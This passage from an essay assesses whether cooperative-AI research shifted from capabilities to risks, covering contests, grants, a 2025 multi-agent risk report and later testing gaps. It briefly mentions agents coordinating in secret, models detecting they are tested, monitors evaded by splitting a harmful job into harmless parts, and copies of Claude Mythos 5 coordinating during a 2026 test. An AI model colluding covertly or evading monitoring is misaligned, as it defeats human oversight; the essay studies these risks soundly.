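There is little sign that people lost interest. A 2023 contest on cooperating with unfamiliar partners attracted 672 entries from 117 teams. In 2024, a contest using Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of language-model agents, drew 878 entries from 197 participants. The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded £657,000 in new grants that year. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 240 people applied for the 2026 fellowships, 35% more than in the first round. One of the 14 fellows will study the circuits inside a model that let agents coordinate in secret.

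These figures measure activity, which is easier to produce than results. A contest can attract hundreds of entries even if none of them work well outside it. Tilli wrote in March 2025 that the foundation's projects typically take years to have a measurable effect and that it was too early to draw conclusions about many of its grants. The best evidence for a stall is that Hammond and colleagues admitted that methods for rewarding cooperation had not really transferred from simple trained agents to language models. That was a serious disappointment for one branch of the research, but it doesn't show that the whole programme failed.

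The 2025 report's focus on risks adds very little to this evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks research on capabilities is equally likely to have stalled or advanced. If the foundation had a 60% chance of publishing a report on risks after a stall and a 50% chance after an advance, seeing the report should raise the reader's estimate of a stall from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.25), or about 55%. The estimate should fall if an advance made such a report more likely than a stall did, which is quite possible because more capable agents also give people more to worry about.

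A document's topic is generally weak evidence of what a field has achieved. For example, a hospital may publish a long report on infections in a year when its surgeons had better results than ever.

### Capabilities after 2025

The field does not seem to have really turned from capabilities to risks, since the Cooperative AI Foundation kept writing about capabilities after February 2025. Nine months later it published *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, in which Tilli argues against running more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Tilli says the games are too simple and models have probably been trained on text about them. Models' behaviour also changes with the wording, and they may detect that they are being tested. Present models aren't very good at pursuing goals either, so an agent might cooperate only because it failed to find a way to exploit its partner, which would give false reassurance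 about a more capable successor.

The essay proposes studying 27 properties of agents in five groups. One group is about modelling other agents, another about communication and commitments, and a third about norms and institutions. Together, these three cover all four capabilities from 2020. A fourth group is about strategic skill.

The remaining group, which includes altruism, spite and how much an agent values the future, is more of a departure. Dafoe and colleagues had taken agents' preferences as given and asked how the agents could do better by cooperating. Tilli treats preferences as something to measure and that training can change. Tilli also does not judge whether any of the 27 properties is desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on how people use the agent. For example, an agent that is hard to exploit may protect its principal from fraud but may also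 refuse a fair compromise.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's other work shows the same mixture. In the summer of 2026, its blog had posts about AI for democracy and about AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, alongside Anderson's article on safety incidents. The June 2026 call for research proposals cites Dafoe and colleagues for the opportunities that agents create and Hammond and colleagues for the risks, in the same sentence. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists four priorities. Three concern realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, and ways to monitor and control groups of agents. The other is infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment, most of which would have fitted into the 2020 agenda.

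The two documents therefore differ more than the field's research did between 2020 and 2025. The research did change in some ways, particularly in its attention to large networks, security and agents' motives. But the idea that the field abandoned capabilities for risks comes mostly from comparing two publications with different purposes.

### Citing the report and using it

People have noticed the 2025 report. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from many published classifications, has a category for multi-agent risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners say the report inspired their June 2026 call, along with one paper from Google DeepMind and one from ARIA, a British government research agency. Anderson uses miscoordination, conflict and collusion to organise a discussion of how companies train groups of agents, and points out that Hammond and colleagues had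 anticipated recent incidents.

Some of this recognition is not independent. The foundation published the report, employs Anderson and was one of the bodies that issued the call. Google DeepMind and ARIA, which produced the other two papers, were among its partners. Even outsiders who cite the report may only be acknowledging that the topic exists.

A better measure of the 2025 report's influence is whether anyone follows its recommendations. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers tested AI systems in isolation. In June 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that most safety evaluations still "analyze models in isolation", and Anderson found few exceptions that August. Anderson also knew of no current monitoring method that did more than follow each agent's record separately, which fails when an attacker splits a harmful job into harmless-looking parts.

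Safety institutes may be a little further along. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* reports that they are starting to develop methods for evaluating how agents interact. But the UK's institute was running a cybersecurity test, rather than one of group behavior, when it saw copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinating in 2026.

Hammond and colleagues had foreseen some of the obstacles to testing. Designing a test requires a specific account of how agents could cause harm, and researchers were still working those accounts out. Agents from rival companies will interact in the real world, so the companies ought to test them together, but each has commercial secrets to protect. Hammond and colleagues suggested that governments could help arrange joint tests through safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

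The classification gives testers a name for what went wrong, but it doesn't remove these obstacles, because it provides neither a procedure for finding the problem nor a threshold at which a company should delay a release. If developers do begin to test agents together routinely, it will be hard to say how much the 2025 report contributed, because the attack on Hugging Face has given them a much more pressing reason to do so.
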